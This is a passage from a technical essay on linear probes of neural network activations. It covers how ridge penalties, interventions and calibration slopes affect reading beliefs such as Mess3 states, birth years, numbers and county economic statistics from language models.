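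Emneby and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) as a reference. DAS finds directions from their effects on the output instead of from decoding. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It rotates the activations into new coordinates, replaces a few of these coordinates with their values from a second input, and rotates back. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the output matches what the swap should produce. For Mess3, Emneby and colleagues swapped two coordinates, because three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom. A successful swap doesn't guarantee that the network normally uses these directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a swap can work by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

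| Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along its directions | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

The unpenalized probe decodes the beliefs almost perfectly, but intervening with it has virtually no effect on the output. As λ increases, the probe loss rises steadily, while the intervention loss falls and then rises. The ridge probe with the lowest intervention loss steers the output about as well as DAS, although interventions were used only to choose λ, not to fit the probe. The triangles decoded from this probe and from the DAS directions are both visibly distorted. For the ridge probe, the distortion is small compared with the spread of the beliefs. Each state's ideal probability has a variance of at least 0.13 in these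 data, so the probe still accounts for at least 97% of that variance.

Overfitting does not explain why steering with the unpenalized probe failed, because that probe had a lower loss on a held-out split than the ridge probe (0.00043 versus 0.0049). Choosing λ by held-out accuracy, the usual practice, would have favoured the unpenalized probe, which was the wrong one for steering.

### Why the unpenalized weights point the wrong way

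As described earlier, unpenalized regression can give large weights to directions that hardly vary, even if their covariance with the target is slight. In Mess3 these covariances can't be accidents of sampling, and Emneby and colleagues leave open where they come from. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. (LayerNorm may create such a direction, because it subtracts the mean of the 64 activations and so leaves one combination that can vary only through rounding.)

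A direction can have a large weight and still contribute little to the decoding. If its correlation with the target is ρ, its weight is ρ times the target's standard deviation divided by its own, but it accounts for only ρ² of the target's variance. With a correlation of 0.001, a direction of variance 10⁻¹⁸ would get a weight of about 400,000 and account for a millionth of the variance in belief. Nearly all the probe's accuracy could come from other directions. But the weights determine the direction of the intervention, and with weights this large, a tiny push along a direction the network doesn't use is enough to move the probe's output to any desired belief.

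The argument explains only why an unpenalized probe is likely to fail, as Emneby and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't prove that ridge regression finds the directions the network uses, or that those directions have high variance. The ridge probe's success is an experimental result from this network and one language model.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a related problem in neuroscience. In one example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so it gives them weights of equal size, although the second contains none of the brain signal. The paper recommends multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements, which gives a pattern showing how strongly each sensor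 reflects the signal. For 150 classification probes on two language models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a large difference between weights and pattern, with median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23, which are angles of more than 70 degrees.

For an unpenalized regression, this multiplication cancels the division by the variances and leaves the covariance of each activation with the target. Emneby and colleagues note that a ridge probe turns toward the direction of these covariances as λ becomes very large. Increasing the penalty therefore gradually shifts the probe from weights suited to reading toward a direction suited to writing. This may be why, on Mess3, the angle to DAS does not grow again beyond the best λ.

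It also limits what the experiment implies about reading beliefs. Two probes can point in almost perpendicular directions and still give nearly the same outputs on ordinary inputs, as the unpenalized and ridge probes do here. The unpenalized outputs are an excellent estimate of the ideal belief, but they are a good estimate of the network's belief only to the extent that it agrees with the ideal one.

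### Setting the scale after the direction

The natural way to combine these results is to handle direction and scale separately. A researcher first chooses λ by intervention and keeps the probe direction it gives. The researcher then regresses the known beliefs for held-out inputs on the probe's outputs, and uses the fitted slope and intercept to rescale those outputs.

The slope that this second step would find on the training data follows directly from the ridge solution. The solution makes the covariance between output and target equal to the variance of the output plus λ/n times the sum of the squared weights. Dividing by the variance of the output gives

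calibration slope = 1 + (λ/n) / (variance of the activations along the probe's direction)

In the car-ownership example this is 1 + 20/80, or 1.25, as before. On training data the slope is never below 1, so a researcher needs held-out data to notice outputs that are too extreme.

For the best Mess3 ridge probe, λ is 0.1 and the variance is 5.1. n depends on how one normalizes the sequence weights, but if they sum to 1 or more, the slope is at most about 1.02. Multiplying the outputs by 1.02 would remove only about 2% of the squared error. The penalty has barely changed the scale of this probe, although it has changed its direction a great deal.

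The DAS row of the table comes closest to a direct test of the two-step procedure. DAS produces no decoded beliefs, so Emneby and colleagues fitted a new linear readout to its two coordinates, using the full data instead of a held-out part. This readout could stretch each coordinate by its own factor. Its error, 0.0032, is only a little lower than the ridge probe's and 34 times the unpenalized probe's, so scale can't explain most of the distortion. Curvature probably explains part of it. After the final LayerNorm, the network computes a score for each symbol and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. The directions that affect its output therefore track logarithms of ratios between probabilities, and no linear readout of these can match the probabilities everywhere.

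Scale matters more with a heavier penalty, and one factor may not be enough. Suppose the penalty keeps 80% of the weight on one direction and 20% on another, as in the earlier ridge example. Suppose also that the first direction distinguishes the first state from the other two, and the second distinguishes the second state from the third. If the beliefs vary equally in both respects, the best single factor is (0.8 + 0.2)/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.47.

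| Belief | Ridge output | Output rescaled by 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | (0.83, 0.09, 0.08) | (1.06, −0.03, −0.03) |
| (0.01, 0.95, 0.04) | (0.07, 0.55, 0.37) | (−0.05, 0.66, 0.39) |

The model assigns 95% probability to a state in both rows, but the rescaled outputs are 106% and 66%. Separate factors of 1.25 and 5 would correct both outputs, though the factor of 5 would also multiply any noise along that direction by five. Separate factors can't correct the outputs if the penalty has turned the probe toward directions that encode other quantities, because the outputs then mix those quantities with the belief.

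The impossible values arise because linear regression doesn't bound its outputs. The three outputs still sum to 1, because the targets do and the constants carry no penalty, and stretching the outputs away from their averages preserves the sum. But with an average of 1/3 and a factor of 1.47, stretching moves any output above 0.79 to above 1 and any output below 0.11 to below 0. Clipping these values to the permitted range hides the problem and doesn't recover the belief. In Mess3, a value of 0.995 would be just as suspect, because no sequence justifies a belief that strong.

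Calibrating a probe against known correct beliefs puts its readings on the ideal observer's scale, which may differ from the network's. For Mess3, the network's predictions offer an independent check. If a state has probability b, the symbol it emits most often comes next with probability 1/3 + 0.659 (b − 1/3). A is that symbol for the first state, so a network that gives A a probability of 0.75 is predicting as if it believed in the first state with probability 0.97. Calibrating the probe against these implied beliefs measures the network's confidence, including any overconfidence that calibrating against the ideal beliefs would hide.

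### A variable planted in ordinary text

Mess3 has three symbols, and an ideal observer can track everything that matters in it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, kept the known ideal belief but made the text much more realistic. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens (words or word fragments) each. At every token, Jerpelea steered the model by adding one of eight unrelated directions to its activations, and a hidden variable determined which one. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features. The hidden variable's eight states form a ring, and at each token it either stays in the same state, with probability 0.95, or moves to one of the two neighbouring states.

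The ideal observer works as in Mess3, except that the probability of a token in a given state comes from Gemma, steered in that state's direction and given the text so far, rather than from a fixed table. Multiplying these probabilities by the ring's transition probabilities gives the update. For the update to be exact, the next token must depend only on the visible text and the current state. Jerpelea therefore rebuilt Gemma's stored computations at every token, so that earlier steering could affect later tokens only through the text.

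A new 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, then learned from scratch to predict this text, without access to Gemma or the states. Jerpelea fitted ridge probes from each of its layers to the ideal observer's beliefs on 4,000 documents and tested them on 1,000 others. The best layer had an R² of 0.49. The state with the highest decoded probability was the true one for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

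One control student learned from unsteered text, and its R² was low. A second learned from text with the same eight directions, but in which the variable jumped to any other state with equal probability. Its R² on the ring documents was 0.41. Most of the original student's score therefore reflects recognizing which direction is active, and Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of the ring. The original student and the second control were indistinguishable in the part of each document before the first change of state, where that knowledge is useless.

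Jerpelea describes the student's belief as a noisier version of the ideal observer's, but R² alone can't distinguish noise in the student from noise in the probe. If the probe is close to the best linear predictor, its response slope equals R², so where the ideal observer gives a state a probability of 0.9, the decoded values average about 0.5. The student's belief may also average 0.5 there, or it may average 0.9, with the probe losing half of the deviation from the mean. If the shrinkage were split evenly, with a slope of 0.7 from observer to student and again from student to probe, the student's belief would average about 0.67.

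Several facts suggest that the shortfall comes from the student rather than the probe. The probe estimated 768 weights per state from about a million tokens, so accidental correlations should be negligible. The student also had a harder task than the ideal observer, because it had to learn the effects of steering from text in which each token carries very little evidence about the state. The second control's shortfall must come partly from its beliefs, because it learned to expect jumps that never occur in the ring documents. In Mess3, the network was clearly one source of error, because the error changed during training even though Farrugia-Roberts used the same probing method throughout.

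But a probe of a single layer can miss a belief that the network holds. For a second process, called RRXOR, Shai and colleagues could not decode the ideal beliefs well from any one layer, but could from all the layers together. The same test would be easy to run on Jerpelea's student. A more direct test would use the student's predictions. Gemma's token probabilities in each of the eight states are known, so a researcher could look for the mixture of states that best reproduces the student's own probabilities. If that mixture also averaged about 0.5 where the ideal observer is at 0.9, the decoded values would need no correction, and dividing their distance from the mean by 0.49 would wrongly attribute the ideal observer's confidence to the student.

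## Birth years and numbers read from language models

A researcher can calculate what a network should believe for Mess3, but not for an ordinary fact such as the year of Karl Popper's birth. For that fact, the researcher can compare a probe's output only with the true year, the year the model gives when prompted, or the changes in that answer when someone edits the activations. These comparisons can require very different corrections.

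### Probes for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted ridge probes to Llama-2's activations at the last token of a name. Their targets included the coordinates of 39,585 places around the world and the death years of 37,539 historical figures. They chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others. In the largest model, the held-out R² was 0.91 for world places and 0.84 for death years, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. If the calibration slope is near 1, these R² values are also the response slopes, and the probe would put a building 10 kilometres north of the average location in the city's data only 3.6 kilometres north of it.

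Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model could have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and no map. A probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, so all the geography would come from the labels. To test this, they trained probes with whole countries left out. The probes still did much better than chance on the missing countries, but they got only the relative positions right, not the absolute ones. They took this as weak evidence that the model represents location and the probe memorizes the conversion to latitude and longitude. If so, the scale of the decoded coordinates comes from the labels.

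Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked models for birth years, populations and other figures, then predicted the models' answers, rather than the true values, from the activations. They used partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary most closely with the target. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions predicted the stated birth years with an R² of 0.91. Heinzerling and Inui then edited the activations along single directions and asked again. As the edit along one direction grew, the answer for Popper's birth year moved from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues found that similar edits change a model's answers about which of two people was born first.

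### The Llama-2-7B experiment

Emneby and colleagues repeated their comparison of probes on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They gave the model each name followed by "was born in 19" and recorded the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name in layer 8, where interventions worked best. The target was the true birth year, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

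They tested a direction by taking two people and replacing the first person's activation along it with the second person's. They then calculated the model's expected decade by multiplying each possible next digit by the probability the model gave it and adding up the results. The intervention loss is the squared difference between this expected decade and the second person's true decade.

| Method | Error on all 8,000 names | Held-out error | Intervention loss (squared decades) | Angle to DAS |
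|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.07 | 0.38 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | – | 6.4 | 0° |

The held-out errors come from separate fits to 80% of the names. In those fits, the training error was 0.05 for the unpenalized probe and 0.27 for the ridge probe. Unlike in Mess3, held-out accuracy shows that the unpenalized probe has fitted accidental correlations. Its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention, because its weights again lie mostly on directions along which the activations hardly vary.

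The ridge probe gives little weight to the first principal direction, whose variance is about 6,700 times that along the probe's own direction, so it did not succeed simply by choosing the directions with the most variance. DAS, which finds its direction from interventions alone, steers slightly better than the ridge probe but decodes much worse. The best linear prediction from the DAS direction leaves 69% of the variance in birth years unexplained.

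Cutting the loss from 13.7 to 7.1 still leaves the model's answer less than halfway to the second person's true decade. If every swap moved the answer the same fraction of the way, that fraction would be only 28%, since (1 − 0.28)² × 13.7 ≈ 7.1.

### How compressed the decoded years are

Emneby and colleagues do not report the response slope of the ridge probe, but the held-out error puts limits on it. The following calculation assumes that the held-out birth years also have a variance of 1 and that the outputs have the right average. Because the target has unit variance, the response slope r equals the covariance between output and target, and the variance of the output is r divided by the calibration slope k. The error is therefore 1 − 2r + r/k, which gives

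r = (1 − error) / (2 − 1/k)

If k is 1, an error of 0.28 means a response slope of 0.72. For people born 30 years after the mean birth year, the decoded year would then be about 22 years after it on average.

But Emneby and colleagues chose λ for its effect on the model's answers, not to minimize held-out error, so k could be well above 1. On training data, k follows from the ridge solution. Here λ/n is 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 and the variance along the probe's direction is 3.83, so k is 1 + 1.25/3.83 = 1.33. If k were also 1.33 on held-out names, the response slope would be 0.58 and the 30 years would shrink to about 17. Overfitting usually makes k lower on new data than on training data, so the true slope probably lies between 0.58 and 0.72.

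Dividing the decoded distances by that slope would make them match the true birth years on average, but it would overstate how far the model's beliefs lie from the average birth year, as in the car-ownership example. For an obscure footballer, the model may have little information beyond the sound of the name, so its best guess may be near the middle of the century.

### Two other yardsticks

The most direct alternative is the year the model gives when asked. Heinzerling and Inui used these answers as targets, and a researcher could rescale probe outputs to match them instead of the true years. But a single answer leaves out the model's uncertainty. If the model gives 60% probability to the 1940s and 40% to the 1980s, its answer will be in the 1940s, while its expected decade is 5.6 (counting the 1940s as 4 and the 1980s as 8), which is in the 1950s. The expected decade that Emneby and colleagues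 calculate is therefore a better target, though their prompt ends in "19", so it can't capture a belief that someone was born in 1897.

The model's answer also comes from the end of the network, so layers after the probed one may add information about the person. A different wording of the question may also change the answer. Heinzerling and Inui used only popular people and places, for which the stated and true values probably often agree, so their results are little help with obscure names for which the two differ. A least-squares fit to the model's answers still pulls its outputs toward the average answer, by about 9% if R² is 0.91.

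The other alternative is to measure how far the model's answer moves under intervention. If an edit that raises the decoded year by ten also raises the answer by ten, the probe's output seems to be on the right scale. This relationship was uneven in Heinzerling and Inui's results for Popper. Along their fifth direction, an edit at 10% of full strength left the answer at 1902. At 20% and 30% it was 1929, at 40% it was 1957, and from 80% upward it was 2012. In the opposite direction, the first edit moved the answer to 1882, and stronger edits hardly moved it further. The estimated scale therefore depends heavily on the size of the edit. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the first step along the top direction changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million.

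The edits also change the model's answers about other properties. In Llama-2-7B, the average rank correlation between the size of an edit and the answer was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for other properties. Some of this effect is legitimate, since a person born later usually dies later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use shared directions for large and small numbers in general, in which case some of the shift in a birth year is not specific to birth years.

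Even if a swap shifted the model's answer smoothly and specifically, the size of the shift would be hard to use for rescaling the probe's outputs. In the experiment by Emneby and colleagues, a swap changes the decoded year by the full difference between the two people's decoded years, which is on average 0.58 to 0.72 of the true difference. If the answer moves by 28% of the true difference, as calculated above, it moves by only 0.4 to 0.5 years for each decoded year. To match the shift in the answer, a researcher would have to roughly halve the outputs' distance from the average, whereas matching the true years would require stretching that distance by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The intervention figure is low partly because the swap changes only one direction at one layer, so the rest of the model's information about the first person can still affect the answer.

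### The same decoder on word statistics

All these corrections assume that the output reflects a belief. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's decoding works without a language model, using static word vectors instead. Each vector is a list of 300 numbers that summarizes which other words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, using three public collections (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). A fourth set, from Wikipedia2Vec, has one vector for each Wikipedia article, so it distinguishes people who share a name. Barenholtz trained the same kind of ridge probe on each set of vectors and on the activations of Llama-2-7B, with the same split into training and test items.

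The averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with about 0.87 and 0.78, respectively, for Llama-2-7B. With the article vectors, most of this difference disappeared. The table covers the items that have an article vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
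|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Most of this accuracy comes from placing people in roughly the right period. The historical figures span nearly 2,800 years, and 99.6% of the variance in their death years lies between centuries. Within a century, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's decoded and true death years was only 0.12. If the probe decodes one death as 1850 and another as 1870, the difference is almost no evidence about who died first.

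The same data contain a clear sign of shrinkage. When Barenholtz replaced each decoded death year from Llama-2-7B with the average decoded year for the person's true century, R² rose from 0.78 to 0.94. Averaging cancels the errors for individual people, but with a response slope of 0.78, each century's average would still lie 22% too close to the overall mean. That would leave 0.22², or about 5%, of the variance unexplained and give an R² of 0.95, very close to the observed value. Dividing each decoded year's distance from the overall mean by 0.78 would therefore put the centuries about where they belong, but it would also widen the nearly meaningless differences within them.

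The same correction would work on the article vectors, which give an R² of 0.80. A researcher could decode Dante's death year from his vector and rescale it to get a well-scaled figure, even though no network has processed his name and so none holds a belief about him. A well-scaled value is therefore not evidence of a belief. That also requires evidence that the model uses the value, and Barenholtz treats causal evidence as a separate matter that such baselines cannot address. For birth years, the intervention results provide some of that evidence.

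Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. The comparison favors the article vectors, because someone has already identified the right person or place and because Wikipedia is also the source of the place data. Llama-2-7B also did better on whole periods left out of training, with an R² of 0.19 against −0.27 for the article vectors. The within-century result may also not carry over to the birth-year experiment, where the ridge probe explains about 72% of the variance even though all 8,000 people come from one century. A static baseline on the same names would show how much of that 72% comes from period vocabulary and fashions in first names.

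For the New York City probes, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used an even simpler baseline, n-gram counts, which record the short sequences in a text. It concludes that the published scores can't distinguish a spatial representation from lexical cues. An R² of 0.22, as in Llama-2-7B, could come largely from street and neighbourhood words in the names, and rescaling the outputs to the size of the city would not make them evidence of a spatial representation.

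### Numbers stored as waves

The probes discussed so far have had roughly the right form. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) studied numbers that appear in the prompt, so there is little doubt about what the model should believe. They gave addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits to two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, then fitted ridge probes to predict the logarithms of the numbers. R² was high on every layer, but fewer than half of each layer's decoded values were within 1% of the correct number.

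These two results are compatible because the numbers cover a wide range. Their base-2 logarithms have a standard deviation of about 8.6, so an R² of 0.9999 would still leave a typical error of 0.086 in the logarithm, or about 6% of the number. If the errors were Gaussian, only about 13% of the decoded values would be within 1% of the true number. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might encode numbers imprecisely or nonlinearly.

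Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found strong evidence of a nonlinear code for numbers. They studied input embeddings, the fixed vectors a network looks up for each token before any processing, in models with a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. Their best probe, designed for embeddings that follow sine waves as the integers increase, identified integers left out of its training with nearly perfect accuracy in most of the models. It consistently outperformed linear and logarithmic probes.

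A sinusoidal code works like the hands of a clock. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe a simple version in which each digit t is a point on a circle, at an angle of 36t degrees. Two activations, the cosine and the sine of the angle, are enough to store it. The best linear prediction of the digit from these two activations is

output = 4.5 − cosine − 3.08 × sine

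| Digit | Cosine | Sine | Linear output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 3.5 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 5.5 |
| 6 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 7.1 |
| 7 | −0.31 | −0.95 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 0.81 | −0.59 | 5.5 |

The outputs have an R² of 0.63 and a calibration slope of exactly 1, and they run from 1.3 to 7.7 instead of from 0 to 9. No formula applied to the output, linear or nonlinear, can separate 0 from 4, because both have the same output. The figures above don't reveal this, since on their own they look like ordinary shrinkage. The best possible formula gives 2 for every output below 4.5 and 7 for every output above it, which raises R² only to 0.76. The activations still identify every digit perfectly, because each digit has its own angle. A number with one such circle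 for each of its digits would have the same problem on a larger scale, since a linear probe could not distinguish a hundreds digit of 0 from a 4, and so could not distinguish 17 from 417.

Levy and Geva fitted circular probes of this kind to numbers up to 2,000. The probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, while a probe with one large circle for the whole value was right for less than 1%. To test whether Llama uses these circles, they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. Depending on the digit, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for an edit along a linear probe's direction. So the model uses the circles to some extent, but probably also represents the number in other ways.

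The pattern extends beyond input embeddings. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, read numbers in ordinary text from every layer of six models, and their sinusoidal probes were more than 80% accurate in nearly all cases. They also compared these probes with the Tuned Lens, a general tool that linearly maps activations to the model's vocabulary. When a long number takes up several tokens, the activations at its last token also contain the earlier parts. The sinusoidal probe recovered the part just before the last with 99% accuracy. The Tuned Lens recovered earlier parts at most two tokens back, and only about half the time, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost most of the number.

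OLMo 2 32B is an exception among the models that Kadlčík and colleagues tested. Its number embeddings show little wave-like regularity and the sinusoidal probe reads them poorly, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It must therefore store the numbers in a usable form that the probe does not match. A researcher who took the poor readings as the model's beliefs would conclude that the model is confused about numbers it adds and subtracts almost without error.

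### Checking for curvature

A first check is to plot the residuals (target minus output) against the output for held-out examples. If the output only needs rescaling, the average residual follows a straight line whose slope is the calibration slope minus 1. A bend means the relationship between output and target is curved. Plotting the residuals against the target would be misleading, because even the best linear predictor looks compressed in that plot.

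In the digit example, the best straight line through the residuals is flat, but the average residual is +0.7 at an output of 1.3, −1.5 at 3.5, +1.5 at 5.5 and −0.7 at 7.7. Replacing the linear rescaling with a curve removes this pattern. Sometimes no other correction is needed, for instance if the probe's output tracks the logarithm of the target. But a curve can't separate cases that have the same output, so the probe may still miss information in the activations even when the corrected residuals show no pattern.

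For the second check, the researcher therefore returns to the activations and fits a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, then compares its held-out error with the linear probe's. If the flexible probe does clearly better, the linear one has the wrong form, and the remedy is to change the probe instead of rescaling its output. Gurnee and Tegmark compared the two using a network with 256 hidden units. For death years in Llama-2-7B, the network had an R² of 0.775 and the linear probe 0.785, so they found no sign that a nonlinear fit would predict better.

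A negative result on this check does not rule out a code that the flexible probe missed. Zhu and colleagues ran the same check on numbers, including in Mistral-7B, and their flexible probe had no clear advantage either. Levy and Geva's circular probes later recovered the digits of 92% of numbers in that model. The two studies used different prompts and ranges of numbers, but the contrast suggests that a general-purpose network can miss a code that is easy to read with a probe of the right form. With thousands of activations as input and a limited set of examples, too many different curves fit the data. A probe built for a suspected code needs less data, but it also needs a control. Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the integers and confirmed that their probe then scored zero.

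## Economic statistics from hidden states and satellite images

Karl Popper's birth year probably appears many times in a language model's training data, but the share of mortgages in arrears in a small rural county may not appear at all. Any belief the model holds about that share would then have to come from other information it learned about the county. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) tested whether a probe can decode such statistics, using data on 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US listed firms, and regions or districts in the UK, Germany and the EU.

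They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the 4,096 activations at the last token in layer 25. They took logarithms of many of the skewed statistics and fitted a ridge probe to predict the true figures from the activations. For counties, no state appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not score well by memorizing state averages. They also let the model finish each sentence and scored its answer. The table gives rank correlations with the truth for some of the statistics.

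| Statistic | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days delinquent | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Firm's total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Firm's cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Firm's price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The probe did better than the model's answers on most statistics, and its lead was largest on the less common ones. It needed only 50 labeled examples to do better on nearly every variable. A reasoning model, Qwen QwQ-32B, used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer and did worse on most variables than a probe on Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from.

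Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models know more than they say, but the probe's training labels could also explain the gap between its estimates and the models' answers. If the activations reflect a county's income, the probe can learn from the labels that poorer counties have more mortgages in arrears, even if the model never draws that inference. For most of the firm statistics, a prompt with only the company's name worked as well as one that also named the statistic, so the probe doesn't seem to depend on an estimate that the model forms in response to the question.

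Another of their experiments removes some of this help. They trained a small neural network on the activations and true values for every variable in a dataset except one, then applied it to that one. It usually did worse than the model's own answers. When they added those answers to the training data as labels for the missing variable, the network beat the answers almost every time, by 7.2 percentage points on average. A network can outperform its own labels because errors in individual answers partly cancel across many counties. This is better evidence about belief, since the labels for the missing variable come from the model, but the network could still have learned something the model doesn't use from the true values of the other variables.

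### What few labels do to extreme counties

These scores show how well a probe orders the counties, but not how far it compresses the extreme ones toward the average. Dividing every output's distance from the average by ten would change neither the rank correlation nor the ordinary correlation that Buckmann and colleagues report as a check.

The squared correlation gives a rough estimate of the response slope, since the two are equal when the outputs are well scaled for prediction. If the ordinary correlation for mortgage delinquency is also about 0.71, the response slope would be 0.50, and a county with a delinquency rate two points above average would get an output only one point above. The population target is a logarithm, so the probe compresses ratios. With a slope of 0.76, it would decode a county 100 times as large as the typical one as 33 times as large.

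Fewer labels should make this worse. If λ stays the same while the training set shrinks from 2,500 counties to 50, λ/n grows fiftyfold, and a direction that kept 80% of its weight under the ridge penalty keeps only 7%. Retuning λ will avoid most of that loss, but the correlation usually still falls with fewer labels, and the response slope falls in proportion to the square of the correlation. A random sample of 50 counties also has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 31 counties in the top 1%, in which case the probe has to extrapolate to them.

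The compression can be measured directly for population. The model recalled the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, so there is little doubt about what it believes for them. Regressing the probe's outputs on those answers would give the response slope on belief in the part of the range where shrinkage matters most.

### How shrinkage changes a difference between groups

Researchers who map wealth from satellite images have worked out this correction problem in more detail. Pettersson and colleagues want to build one wealth map of Africa that researchers can reuse across studies, for example to compare places that received aid with places that did not. Their true values are the average wealth scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, of about 69,000 survey clusters of 20 to 30 households each. A neural network predicts each cluster's score from a satellite image about 7 kilometres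 across.

On held-out clusters, the network had an R² of about 0.75 and a response slope of 0.79. The error formula used for birth years then gives a calibration slope of about 0.95, so the outputs are, if anything, slightly too extreme for prediction.

Write the output as

z = ky + m + noise

where y is the true wealth and k is the response slope. If k and m are the same in two groups and the noise averages zero in both, then m cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's, and the difference in outputs is k times the true difference. Suppose that treated villages have an average wealth of 45 and control villages 35, with k = 0.79 and m = 6.85. The outputs average 42.4 and 34.5, so a true difference of 10 becomes 7.9.

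### Dividing by the response slope

Linear calibration reverses this arithmetic. The researcher sets aside some labelled clusters, regresses the outputs on the true values to estimate k and m, and replaces every output z with (z − m)/k. In the example, 42.4 becomes 45 and 34.5 becomes 35. Because this is the classical estimator, it suits averages of many villages better than estimates for single villages.

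The division is correct only if the model's average output is the same for aided and unaided villages with the same true wealth. Pettersson and colleagues illustrate this condition with income and gender. Among people with the same high income, the model's errors must not predict who is a woman.

### Tweedie's correction

Linear calibration stretches all outputs by the same factor. Tweedie's correction lets the stretch depend on how common each output is. The underlying formula, from 1956, applies to a measurement that equals some quantity plus Gaussian noise with a variance of σ². The average of the quantity, given the measurement, is

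measurement + σ² × score

The score is the slope of the logarithm of the measurements' density at that point. Just above a peak, the density is falling, so the score is negative and the formula lowers the estimate toward the peak. In the car-ownership example, an activation of 70 has a score of −20/80 = −0.25 and the noise variance is 16, so the formula gives 70 + 16 × (−0.25) = 66, the posterior mean found earlier.

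A posterior mean is itself shrunk, so this is the opposite of what a researcher with shrunken outputs needs. Pettersson and colleagues therefore assume Berkson error, in which the truth equals the output plus independent noise. Under that assumption, the formula gives the average output at each true value, and reversing it gives

corrected output = output − σ² × score

To apply it, they estimate σ² from the network's errors, fit a smooth density curve to all the outputs, and find the slope of its logarithm, called the score, at each output. Suppose the outputs are Gaussian with mean 30 and variance 75, and σ² is 25. An output of 45 has a score of −15/75 = −0.2, so the corrected value is 45 + 25 × 0.2 = 50. Linear calibration gives the same answer, because the response slope is 75/100 and 30 + 15/0.75 = 50. With the correct σ², the two methods differ only when the outputs are not Gaussian,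 for instance when they cluster around one peak for villages and another for cities.

The choice of density strongly affects comparisons between groups. An earlier form of the method, still used in the proofs in Pettersson and colleagues' appendix, adds the score and then divides by k, using a separate density for each group. Suppose the car-ownership model's beliefs average 45 in one region and 55 in another, with equal numbers of towns in each. Using the density of all the towns pulls every reading toward 50 and shrinks the difference from 10 to about 8. If each region has its own density, readings are pulled toward their own region's average, so the averages stay at 45 and 55.

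This is true of any data, because a density's score averages to zero over that same density. In the earlier form, the score therefore has no effect on a group difference, and only the division by k corrects it, exactly as in linear calibration. The published form subtracts the score without dividing by k, so it must use the density of all the outputs together. With separate densities, it would leave the shrunken difference unchanged.

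### Fresh labels or a different training loss

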